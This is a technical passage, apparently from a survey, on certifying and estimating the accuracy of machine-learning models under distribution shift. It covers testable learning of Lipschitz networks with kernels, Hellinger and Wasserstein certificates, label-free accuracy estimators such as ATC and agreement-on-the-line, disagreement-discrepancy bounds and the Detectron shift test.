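A predictor that is always two days off has a loss of 2. The quantities opt and λ are defined as in classification, with losses in place of error rates. An accepted predictor must have a test loss of at most λ + opt + ε, and the learner must accept when the two marginals are equal. If some network has a loss of one day at each hospital, an accepted predictor's test loss is at most three days plus ε. Stavropoulos has since removed the opt term for classification, but this regression guarantee still contains it.

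The results cover networks with Lipschitz activations, whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in their input. A tiny change in a patient's record can flip a halfspace's label, so the earlier learners needed training distributions that put few inputs near any hyperplane. Learners for Lipschitz networks do not need this condition because the network's output changes gradually.

### A polynomial close to the network

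Suppose first that all training inputs lie in a ball of radius R. The proof replaces the network f with a polynomial p that satisfies

|p(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the ball.

This is called uniform approximation. It holds at every point of the ball, so it holds for every test distribution inside the ball. The learner rejects if any test input lies outside.

For halfspaces, sandwiching polynomials provided this protection against unknown test distributions. Uniform approximation could not, because a halfspace jumps from −1 to +1 and a polynomial, being continuous, must be wrong by at least 1 somewhere near the jump. Networks with Lipschitz activations have no jumps, and classical theorems supply polynomials that approximate them uniformly.

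The degree of the polynomial depends heavily on the activation. For z between −1 and 1, the quadratic 1/16 + z/2 + z²/2 is within 1/16 of the ReLU. Because the ReLU has a corner at zero, the error shrinks only in proportion to one over the degree, and reaching 0.0001 takes a degree of about 1,400. The sigmoid has no corner, and a cubic is within about 0.0001 of it on the same interval.

### Using a kernel

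A polynomial of degree 10 in 100 coordinates has about 47 trillion coefficients, too many to fit one by one. A kernel avoids this. It is a function K(x, z) that equals the inner product of two long lists of features, one for x and one for z, but is easy to compute without writing out the lists. When x and z are single numbers, for example, 1 + xz + (xz)² is the inner product of (1, x, x²) and (1, z, z²). With many coordinates,

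K(x, z) = 1 + x·z + (x·z)² + … + (x·z)^ℓ

does the same for all products of at most ℓ coordinates. It takes one inner product and a few powers to compute. For deeper sigmoid networks, the algorithm nests several such kernels inside one another.

The representer theorem, a standard result, then reduces the number of unknowns to the number of sample points. For any polynomial in this family, there is a weighted sum of the functions K(z, x), with one weight for each sample point z, that takes the same values at the sample points and whose sum of squared coefficients is no larger.

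### The algorithm

1. Draw m labelled training examples and m unlabelled test inputs. These are the reference points.
2. Using the training reference points alone, find the weighted sum p̂ of kernel functions that fits the labels best, subject to a limit on its size. This is kernel regression.
3. Describe every input x by a list φ(x) of 2m numbers, the values K(x, z) for all reference points z from both hospitals.
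4. Draw fresh unlabelled inputs from both hospitals. For each hospital, compute the feature covariance matrix, which contains the average product of every pair of entries of φ(x).
5. Reject if some weighted sum of the features has an average square more than 1 + ρ times as large on the fresh test inputs as on the fresh training inputs. Otherwise accept, and output p̂, cut off at the largest and smallest possible labels.

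The two matrices determine the average square of every weighted sum, so finding the largest ratio in step 5 is an eigenvalue calculation. Fresh inputs are necessary because φ depends on the reference points, so those points are not a fair sample for testing it.

To see why an accepted predictor is safe, let f\* be the network that attains λ, with training loss λ_train and test loss λ_test. By the representer theorem, some weighted sum p\* of the features is close to f\* on the reference points from both hospitals. If the features used only A's points, p\* might match f\* only at A. Distances below are root mean squares, as in the moment-matching proof.

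- The test loss of p̂ is at most λ_test plus the test distance from p̂ to f\*. Replacing f\* with p\* changes this distance by little more than ε.
- The difference between p̂ and p\* is itself a weighted sum of the features. Since the learner accepted, the test distance between them is at most slightly larger than the training distance.
- The training distance is at most the sum of the two training losses, which are about opt for p̂ and λ_train for p\*.

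These add up to λ + opt + 5ε. The test has to cover all weighted sums at once because p\* depends on B's labels and is therefore unknown. The factor of 32 from the moment-matching classifier does not appear because the loss is already a distance and the proof doesn't need to square it.

### Why the comparison is relative

Checking that the entries of the two matrices are close is not enough, because a function of moderate size can have enormous weights. If two reference patients are nearly identical, weights of 1,000,000 and −1,000,000 on them almost cancel. The average square multiplies the matrix entries by products of weights, here about 10¹², so a difference of one part in a billion in a single entry could change the result by 1,000. A ratio of average squares does not depend on the size of the weights.

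The ratio also detects directions in which the training data doesn't vary. Suppose two laboratory measurements always agree at hospital A but sometimes differ at B. Their difference is zero for every patient at A, so the ratio of its average square at B to that at A is infinite, and a test that includes this function rejects. This is the right result, because A's labels contain no information about how a patient's outcome depends on that difference.

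If there is no shift, the ratios must stay close to 1 in samples of moderate size. The theorem ensures this by requiring the training distribution to be hypercontractive, as the filters for single test points do. The learner doesn't need to know this distribution exactly, since it compares two samples. But the test ignores the labels, so, like the original moment test, it can reject harmless shifts.

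For a single sigmoid neuron with inputs and weights of length at most 1, a straight line is within about 0.005 of the sigmoid, so degree 1 is enough. For an excess loss of 0.1, the test allows an increase in average squares of only four parts in a million. With a failure probability of 10% and all unspecified constants set to 1, the published formulas require about 230 million reference points from each hospital and more than 10²⁹ fresh inputs.

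### Running times for different networks

In the table, k is the number of neurons in the first hidden layer, and M is the largest absolute value a label can have. The depth t is 2 for a network with one hidden layer. The weights have fixed limits.

| Networks | Training inputs in the unit ball | Subgaussian training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, one hidden layer | polynomial in d, M and 1/ε | d^poly(k·log(M/ε)) |
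| Single ReLU | poly(d, M)·2^O(1/ε) | d^poly(log(M)/ε) |
| Sigmoid, depth t | poly(d, M)·2^O((log 1/ε)^(t−1)) | d^poly(k·log M·(log 1/ε)^(t−1)) |
| Any 1-Lipschitz activations, depth t | poly(d, M)·2^Õ(k^1.5·2^(t−1)/ε) | d^poly(k·2^(t−1)·log(M)/ε) |

For inputs in the unit ball, these running times match the best known for learning the same networks without distribution shift. Certifying the test set therefore adds little running time here, unlike for monotone functions and convex sets. For a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs, statistical query algorithms need time d^poly(1/ε) even without shift.

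Accuracy is cheap for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and expensive for ReLUs. Halving ε doubles the exponent for a ReLU, so its running time is polynomial in d only if ε is at least of order 1/log d. (Chandrasekaran and colleagues print this inequality the wrong way round.)

Width matters most for general activations, where quadrupling the number of neurons multiplies the exponent by eight. For sigmoid networks in the unit ball, width matters only through the total size of the weights.

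Each extra sigmoid layer multiplies the exponent by about log(1/ε). For general activations, the polynomial's degree contains a factor W^(t−1), where t is the depth and W is the sum of the absolute weights after the first layer. The table treats W as a small constant, but with W = 100 and t = 10, this factor alone is 10¹⁸.

### Training inputs without a fixed limit

Gaussian inputs are not confined to any ball, and no polynomial stays close to a sigmoid everywhere, because a non-constant polynomial grows without limit. The kernel also saves no time when inputs are unbounded. The learner therefore returns to matching moments and fitting a polynomial, and the proof handles inputs outside the ball separately.

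At hospital A, the danger is that the polynomial becomes huge outside the ball. If its degree is roughly proportional to R, its size there grows roughly like e^R, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The training distribution's tails must therefore fall faster than exponentially, like e^(−R^(1+γ)) for some γ > 0, so that for large enough R the small probability of landing outside the ball outweighs the polynomial's size. Exponential tails might not fall fast enough.

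At hospital B, the algorithm clips its predictions at ±M, so each input outside the ball can add only a limited error. Because the moments match, there are few such inputs, by the same inequality that limited the inputs beyond a distant hyperplane.

The argument requires a polynomial whose degree grows almost linearly with R. Deep sigmoid networks can meet this requirement because the first layer's sigmoids output only values between 0 and 1. Later layers therefore work on a range that does not depend on R, and only the first layer's polynomial needs a degree that grows with R. If every layer's polynomial had to cover a range proportional to R, the degrees would multiply and the total would grow like a higher power of R.

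### Why the test labels need a limit

Every wrong label counts equally in classification, but in regression one patient's error can dominate the average. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that regression therefore requires some assumption about the size of the test labels, even for linear functions.

Suppose every training input and label is 0. At hospital B, one patient in 100 million has an input of length 10,000, and the rest have input 0 and label 0. The rare patient's label is either 0 or 10,000, and in both cases a linear function fits all the data. A learner with a million test inputs has a 1% chance of seeing such a patient, so it must accept almost as often as it would without a shift.

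Whatever the learner predicts for the rare patient, it is off by at least 5,000 in one of the two cases. Its average squared error is at least 5,000²/100,000,000 = 0.25, a loss of at least 0.5, even though λ and opt are both zero. A larger sample does not help, because the patient could be even rarer and the label even larger. Limiting the average squared label at B is not enough either, since that average is at most 1 in this example.

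A limit on any higher moment of the labels is enough. If the average fourth power of the labels is at most 1, capping them at ±10 changes the loss by at most 0.1, so the learner can use the capped labels. A hospital can often justify such a limit from what the label means. If the label is length of stay, for example, it may be that no stay in its records can exceed a year.

### What the certificate covers

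The certified predictor is a kernel regressor, and the neural networks serve only as the benchmark. If a small network would do well at both hospitals, the regressor does nearly as well at B. The theorem does not cover networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method.

The proof seems to extend to a trained network that meets the same limits on depth and weights, since a polynomial approximates that network too. But for networks of practical size, the polynomial would need an extremely high degree. The Chow-matching tester can check a deep network classifier, but only relative to a class of simpler rules.

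Chandrasekaran and colleagues report no experiments with their algorithm, and no one else appears to have run any. Later TDS papers, such as *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, return to classification and do not extend the neural network results.

### Certificates for shifts of a stated size

Another line of work starts from a trained network and asks how badly it could do on any distribution within a given distance of the original. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, give such a bound for the Hellinger distance H. For two distributions with probabilities p(z) and q(z),

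H² = 1 − Σ √(p(z)·q(z)),

where z is an input together with its label. H is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

The bound has a simple geometric form. The square roots √p(z) make up a vector of length 1, because the probabilities sum to 1. The angle θ between the two hospitals' vectors satisfies cos θ = 1 − H². If the network's error at A is e, let α be the angle with sin²α = e. This is the angle between A's vector and the part of the space where the network is right. Moving to hospital B turns the vector by θ, so

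error at B ≤ sin²(α + θ),

as long as the angles add up to at most 90 degrees.

For a network with an error of 5% at A, α is 12.9 degrees. A distance of H = 0.1 adds 8.1 degrees, so the error at B is at most 12.9%. For H = 0.2 the bound is 24%, and for H = 0.3 it is 37%. No smaller bound holds for all shifts of a given size. For example, if the patients whom the network misclassifies grow from 5% to 12.9% of the population and nothing else changes, H is 0.1 and the error at B equals the bound.

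This certificate needs no concept class and no λ, because a change in the labelling rule counts towards H. It also doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to language models such as BERT and to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They describe it as the first non-trivial certificate of this kind at that scale.

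In another experiment, a classifier was trained on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the correct label, and the colours were then swapped in part of the test set. Suppose a classifier relies on colour alone and is perfect before the swap. If 10% of the digits change colour, H is 0.23 and the bound is 10%, which equals the classifier's error.

H is hard to determine. In the colour experiment it was known because the experimenters chose the share of swapped digits. Under covariate shift, H depends only on the inputs, so it could in principle be estimated from unlabelled data, but Weber and colleagues call doing so in practice largely an open problem. The earlier examples for total variation also apply to H, so without further assumptions no realistic sample can certify that H is small.

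### Measuring how far inputs move

Like total variation, H is 1 even if B's instruments only round their readings. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that A's inputs must move to become B's, so rounding barely affects it.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, use this distance to certify a network that receives its inputs with random noise added. If an input moves by a distance r that is small compared with the noise, its noisy versions before and after the move overlap heavily, so the network usually gives the same answers. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the chance of a correct answer falls by at most

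ψ(r) = erf( r / (2√2·σ) ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. Different patients may move by different distances. But ψ is concave, so its average over the patients is at most its value at their average distance. With σ = 0.5 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, accuracy falls by at most 8 percentage points. Doubling the noise roughly halves this loss, but may make the network less accurate to begin with.

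Kumar and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.1% on small colour photographs under colour shifts of any size. The random change was to show the network one randomly chosen colour channel. After rescaling, that channel looks the same however strong the channels were.

The distance requires every moved input to keep its label. Suppose 10% of A's patients have a disease and 12% of B's do. Matching A's patients to B's would require changing some labels, so the distance is infinite and the certificate guarantees nothing.

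The radius is again hard to check. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) assumes covariate shift and bounds the increase in loss by the radius times a limit on how fast the loss can change with the input. The radius can be a confidence bound computed from data. But *Concave Certificates* (2026) notes that the radius needed to allow for sampling error shrinks only like N^(−1/n) for N samples in n dimensions. With 20 measurements per patient, halving that radius takes about a million times as much data, even if the two hospitals have identical patient populations.

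*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) works with scores instead of measuring distances between whole inputs. Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. It builds the set from a score for how badly each label fits the input. The distribution of the true labels' scores at B is unknown, but two distributions computed from unlabelled inputs bound it from below and above. A hospital can use them to calculate, without test labels, a limit on how far the 90% can fall. This limit applies to the sets, not to the network's accuracy, and it can be loose without prior knowledge of the shift.

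## How far can accuracy be estimated without a certificate?

A hospital with a large trained network and a set of unlabelled patients can't realistically run any of the TDS learners described so far, but it can estimate the network's accuracy on those patients. On benchmark data, the best estimates are often within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. On some shifts they are off by 10 or 20 points, and most methods don't flag these errors.

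### Estimates from one network's confidence

The simplest estimate of a classification network's accuracy is its average confidence on the test data, where its confidence on an input is the highest probability it gives to any class. This assumes that the network is calibrated on that data, so that, for example, it is right on 90% of the inputs to which it gives 90% confidence. Most networks are overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a constant, corrects this on data from the training source but often fails on data from elsewhere.

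Another estimate, called difference of confidences, subtracts the fall in average confidence from the known accuracy at hospital A. If the accuracy at A is 92% and average confidence falls from 95% at A to 85% at B, the estimate for B is 82%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). Suppose a network errs on 8% of its validation data, which are held-back labelled examples from A. ATC finds the confidence threshold that 8% of the validation examples fall below, say 0.62. If 21% of B's patients fall below 0.62, ATC predicts an error of 21% on B.

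ATC assumes that the share of patients below the cut-off equals the error rate at B, as it does at A by construction. Those patients need not be the ones the network gets wrong. If B treats a new kind of patient whom the network misdiagnoses with high confidence, the share below the cut-off stays at 8% while the error rate rises.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC estimates accuracy correctly in one artificial setting. The inputs have one feature that determines the label and another that is only correlated with the label, and only the strength of that correlation changes between the training and test data. If the range of the first feature also narrows, ATC overestimates the accuracy.

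### Estimates from disagreement

Another approach is to train a second network on the same data with different random choices. If the two disagree on 12% of B's patients, the estimated error is 12%. This works if the networks are calibrated as a group, so that, for example, when 70% of all possible training runs would call a type of scan cancerous, 70% of those scans are cancerous. The second network then matches the first as often as the true label does. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), agreement between two such networks is close to their accuracy on data from the training source. On shifted data, both networks may make the same mistakes, which this estimate misses.

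The table shows the average absolute error of each accuracy estimate, in percentage points, across several shifts tested by Garg and colleagues. They applied temperature scaling throughout, and used a version of ATC that measures confidence by how concentrated the probabilities are.

| Test data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Two-network disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
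| CIFAR-10 photographs, collected again | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet photographs, collected again or redrawn | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews by new users | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The last two rows show a documented failure of all four methods. The test images belong to the same broad categories as the training images but show subtypes absent from training, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. ATC is still the best of the four, but an estimate that is off by 18 points is of little use to a hospital.

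### Agreement on the line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses disagreement without assuming calibration. Miller and colleagues had earlier plotted many models' accuracies on one data source against their accuracies on another. For many shifts, the points lie almost exactly on a line after each accuracy is converted with Φ⁻¹, which gives the position on the standard bell curve below which that proportion lies. Finding this line requires test labels. Baek and colleagues observed that the agreement between pairs of neural networks, which can be measured without labels, follows nearly the same line.

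1. Collect at least three networks and measure how often each pair agrees on A's data and on B's.
2. Convert these proportions with Φ⁻¹ and fit a line, with slope a and intercept b.
3. For a network with accuracy p at A, predict an accuracy of Φ(a·Φ⁻¹(p) + b) at B.

When CIFAR-10 is the training source and the test set is CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect the same kind of photographs, the agreement line has slope 0.857 and intercept −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the agreement line gives an estimate of 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and the true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

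Baek and colleagues' refined version also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the test data. On seven of the eight shifts where the relation held, its accuracy estimates were off by about 2 percentage points or less on average, and on the eighth by 3.9. The networks can be snapshots from a single training run. But the two lines coincide only for neural networks, not for models such as random forests, and the relation has been observed but not proved in general.

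It breaks down on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides in which the task is to detect cancer at a new hospital. Networks that do equally well at the old hospitals differ widely at the new one, so their accuracies don't fall on a line. The refined estimate was off by 5.5 points and ATC by 11.9. The agreements don't fall on a line either, so the user can at least see that the estimate may be unreliable. The other estimates have no comparable check.

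Estimating accuracy from disagreement takes more care with language models, because developers usually fine-tune them briefly from one pretrained model. The resulting networks resemble each other and agree too often on new data, which may also explain why disagreement did so badly on the Amazon reviews above. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making such networks differ. Only starting each network's last layer from different random values worked reliably. On questions about Amazon reviews, this gave estimates with an average relative error of 6.3%, compared with 10.3% when only the order of the training data varied and 16.2% when each network saw a different subset of the data. These experiments used GPT-2 and OPT-125M, which are very small by current standards.

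### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate every classifier's accuracy without assumptions about the shift. Even if we know A's labelled distribution and B's input distribution exactly, more than one labelling of B's patients may fit both, as in the earlier example with flipped labels, and some classifier will be more accurate under one labelling than under another. Estimating an arbitrary classifier's accuracy therefore requires assumptions strong enough to determine how B's labels depend on the inputs. If we knew this, we could also work out the best classifier for B.

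The problem remains even if only two ordinary kinds of shift are possible. Suppose half of A's patients have a disease, and a blood test comes back high for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. A classifier that calls everyone with a high result sick is wrong for 20% of A's patients. The share of high results is 60% at A and 78% at B.

- Under covariate shift, a given result means the same at both hospitals. The classifier is wrong on a quarter of the high results and an eighth of the low ones, so its error at B is about 22%.
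- Under label shift, the disease is more common at B but affects the blood test in the same way. In that case 80% of B's patients are sick, and the error is 14%.

An estimator gets the same data in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. If we know the shift is covariate shift and A treats every kind of patient that B does, we can estimate the error at B by reweighting A's mistakes. But we need to know how much more or less common each kind of patient is at B, which is hard to determine for inputs such as images.

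### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

ATC remains a strong baseline, but it is usually too optimistic. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tested it on ten collections of images and one of online comments. For ordinarily trained networks, its accuracy estimates were off by 6.6 points on average and too high in 71% of cases. Estimates from average confidence were off by 10.9 points on average and too high in 90% of cases.

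If a classifier's true error is 20%, an estimate from about 24 randomly chosen, labelled test cases is also off by roughly 6.6 points on average. That estimate needs no assumption about the shift and is about as likely to be too high as too low. Label-free estimates are therefore most useful where even a few dozen labels are unavailable, as when outcomes take years to appear.

Newer methods beat ATC on some shifts and lose on others. *ALSA* (2025) introduces a method based on reference points among a network's raw scores. One version's estimates were off by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10, compared with 4.6 for ATC. On artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the same version was off by 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 for ATC.

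An estimate's error can also depend heavily on how one measures confidence. One test in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) used a cardiac classification task with synthetic shifts and only patients from the two rarest classes. ATC was off by 3.2 points when it used the largest class probability, but by 18.8 points when it used energy, another common score. Temperature scaling with a separate constant for each class reduced the error of average confidence from 15.1 points to 4.4.

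*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the unreliability to existing methods taking all their evidence from the network under evaluation, whose outputs are also biased under shift. The paper adds a large general-purpose model as a second source of evidence. This can help when the second model is accurate where the first is not, but its accuracy on the new data is just as hard to verify.

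Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, similarly used large language models to predict which answers of four text classifiers were wrong across 15 domains. Ranking the domains by these predictions matched the true order of accuracy better than ranking them by how far the data had drifted. The rankings were more reliable when accuracy varied widely between domains and when the predicted mistakes resembled the real ones. A user without labels can't check the second condition. Even with a correct ranking, a hospital can't tell whether the accuracy in its own domain is acceptable.

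The suitability filter of Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) returns a decision instead of a number. The user sets the largest acceptable fall in accuracy. The filter then learns from hospital A's labelled data how likely each prediction is to be correct, averages these probabilities at both hospitals and applies a statistical test. It outputs "suitable" if the test shows that the fall is within the limit, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On satellite images, it detected every fall of more than 3 percentage points.

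This seems to closely resemble the choice between accepting and rejecting a test set in TDS learning. But the filter limits wrong approvals only if its probabilities are also calibrated on B's patients. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that this calibration can't be guaranteed without assumptions about the shift. They suggest allowing for calibration error by setting a stricter limit on the fall in accuracy and running regular quality checks.

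### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, bound the error instead of estimating it. They start from an identity. If one rule labels both sources, a network's test error equals its training error plus the amount by which it disagrees with that rule more often on test inputs than on training inputs. Nobody knows the true rule, so they train a stand-in, called the critic, to agree with the network h on training inputs and disagree with it on test inputs. For a critic c, n held-back training examples and m held-back test inputs, the bound is

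err(h; test) ≤ err(h; train) + ( Pr_test[h ≠ c] − Pr_train[h ≠ c] ) + √( (n + 4m)·ln(1/δ) / (2nm) ),

where the first two terms on the right come from the samples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the network errs on 8% of the training examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of training inputs and 20% of test inputs. With 5,000 examples from each source and δ = 1%, the last term is 4.8 points, so the bound is about 30%. With only 68 test inputs, as in some of Rosenfeld and Garg's data sets, the last term alone is at least 18 points.

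The difference in brackets defines localized discrepancy. A TDS learner has to bound it for every rule in a neighbourhood. Rosenfeld and Garg use gradient descent to search for one rule that makes it large, among linear functions of the network's internal features or of its raw output scores. The search may miss the worst rule, which is NP-hard to find in general for halfspaces.

The bound therefore rests on one unproved assumption, that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is plausible because the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular network fail, so a deliberate search should find a rule with a larger discrepancy than the true one. They also note that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, up to sampling error, so the derivation only restates the problem in a form that is easier to judge.

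In experiments on 11 image collections, the bound held in 98.9% of cases when the critic used the raw scores and in every case when it used the full features. However, the bounds were 15 points from the true error on average with raw scores and 28 with full features, compared with 6.7 for ATC.

Rosenfeld and Garg predicted one failure, which involves domain-adversarial training. These methods penalize a network if its features reveal which source an input came from. A critic that uses those features can't easily produce different outputs for the two sources, so it finds little disagreement even when the network is often wrong. With these methods, the raw-score bound held in only 75% of cases.

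*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the search itself can fail. Rosenfeld and Garg use a smooth loss function in place of a count of disagreements. With more than two classes, minimizing this loss can fail to maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data. For example, the critic should disagree on any input that is more common at B than at A, but with ten classes, the best critic under the smooth loss may still agree if the input is less than 1.8 times as common at B as at A. The search then finds too little disagreement, and the error bound can be too low.

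Marchant and colleagues' replacement loss gave a larger discrepancy than the original loss in almost 80% of 130 comparisons. But when they repeated the original experiments, the bounds failed more often than a small δ allows, whichever loss they used.

Mishra and Liu raise the opposite criticism, that on inputs both hospitals share, the critic disagrees more than any plausible true rule would. They therefore give less weight to test inputs that resemble training inputs. This reduced the average gap from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds fell from 99% to 93%. The two criticisms are compatible because one concerns the worst rule and the other concerns the true rule. Searching harder for the worst rule makes the bound more likely to hold, while ruling out implausible critics makes it tighter but adds an assumption.

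### Detectron

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, turns the idea behind Rejectron into a test called Detectron. The test raises an alarm if a shift looks harmful to a given classifier f, but it doesn't estimate f's accuracy.

1. Train a new classifier to fit A's labelled data and to disagree with f on a small set of N test inputs. Each test input has a weight of 1/(N + 1) so that, as in Rejectron, all the test inputs together can't outweigh one training example.
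2. Remove the test inputs on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat for up to five classifiers, and record the share of test inputs removed.
3. Do the same with 100 sets of N fresh inputs from A.
4. Raise the alarm if the share at B is higher than in 95% of the runs on A's inputs.

Learning to disagree should be hard on familiar inputs, because the new classifiers must also do well on A's data. A second version measures the uncertainty of the classifiers' combined predictions instead of counting disagreements.

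Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, Camelyon17 and heart disease records from several hospitals, with 100 random test sets of each size. The table gives the detection rates of the second version, with the best result among seven earlier methods in brackets. All the methods raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted samples.

| Data | 10 test inputs | 20 test inputs | 50 test inputs |
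|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 35% (33%) | 56% (52%) | 92% (74%) |
| Camelyon17 | 97% (42%) | 100% (62%) | 100% (89%) |
| Heart disease | 45% (15%) | 88% (51%) | 100% (98%) |

Ten unlabelled slides are thus almost always enough to detect the shift on which the accuracy estimates failed. But on CIFAR-10.1, Detectron misses the shift in about two-thirds of samples of ten images, so failing to detect a shift is weak evidence that a classifier is safe. Marchant and colleagues found that Detectron's loss has the same kind of flaw as Rosenfeld and Garg's loss. On heart disease records with five severity levels and ten test inputs, their correction raised the chance that a shifted sample scores above an unshifted one from 82% to 91%.

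An alarm from Detectron doesn't prove that the shift is harmful either. The supporting theorem shows only that excess disagreement implies a shift. All three data sets contain shifts that reduce accuracy, so the experiments don't show how Detectron responds to harmless ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor designed to tell the two kinds of shift apart. D3M learns a distribution over possible last layers for the network, draws many of them and records the highest rate at which any draw disagrees with the network's usual answers. It needs no training data after deployment. The paper proves that D3M detects harmful shifts and rarely flags harmless ones, under assumptions about the shift and the true labels.

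### The methods beside a TDS certificate

TDS learning also depends on something nobody can check without test labels, because even the sharpest guarantee, from Stavropoulos, contains the joint error λ. But if λ is larger than expected and the theorem's other conditions hold, the error of an accepted classifier can rise only by a known multiple of the excess, whereas no such limit applies when the assumption behind ATC fails.

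| Method | Assumption | Computation | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDS certificate | Training inputs follow a suitable distribution, and one rule in the class does well on both sources (small λ) | Compares averages or counts on test inputs with set limits, then accepts or rejects | If λ is large, the error bound grows with it, and the user can't tell |
| ATC | The share of inputs below the confidence cut-off equals the error rate on test data | That share | The estimate is wrong by an unknown amount, with no warning |
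| Two-network disagreement | The networks are calibrated as a group on test data | How often they disagree | Shared mistakes make the estimate too optimistic |
| Agreement on the line | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | A line fitted to pairs of networks | The estimate is unreliable, but scattered agreements usually give a warning |
| Suitability filter | Estimated chances of being correct are calibrated on test data | A statistical test of the fall in accuracy | It may approve unsuitable classifiers too often |
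| Disagreement discrepancy | The true rule's discrepancy is at most the critic's | An upper bound on the error | The true error can exceed the bound |
| Detectron | Disagreement is easier to learn on test inputs exactly when the shift is harmful | Excess disagreement over fresh training inputs | It misses harmful shifts or flags harmless ones |
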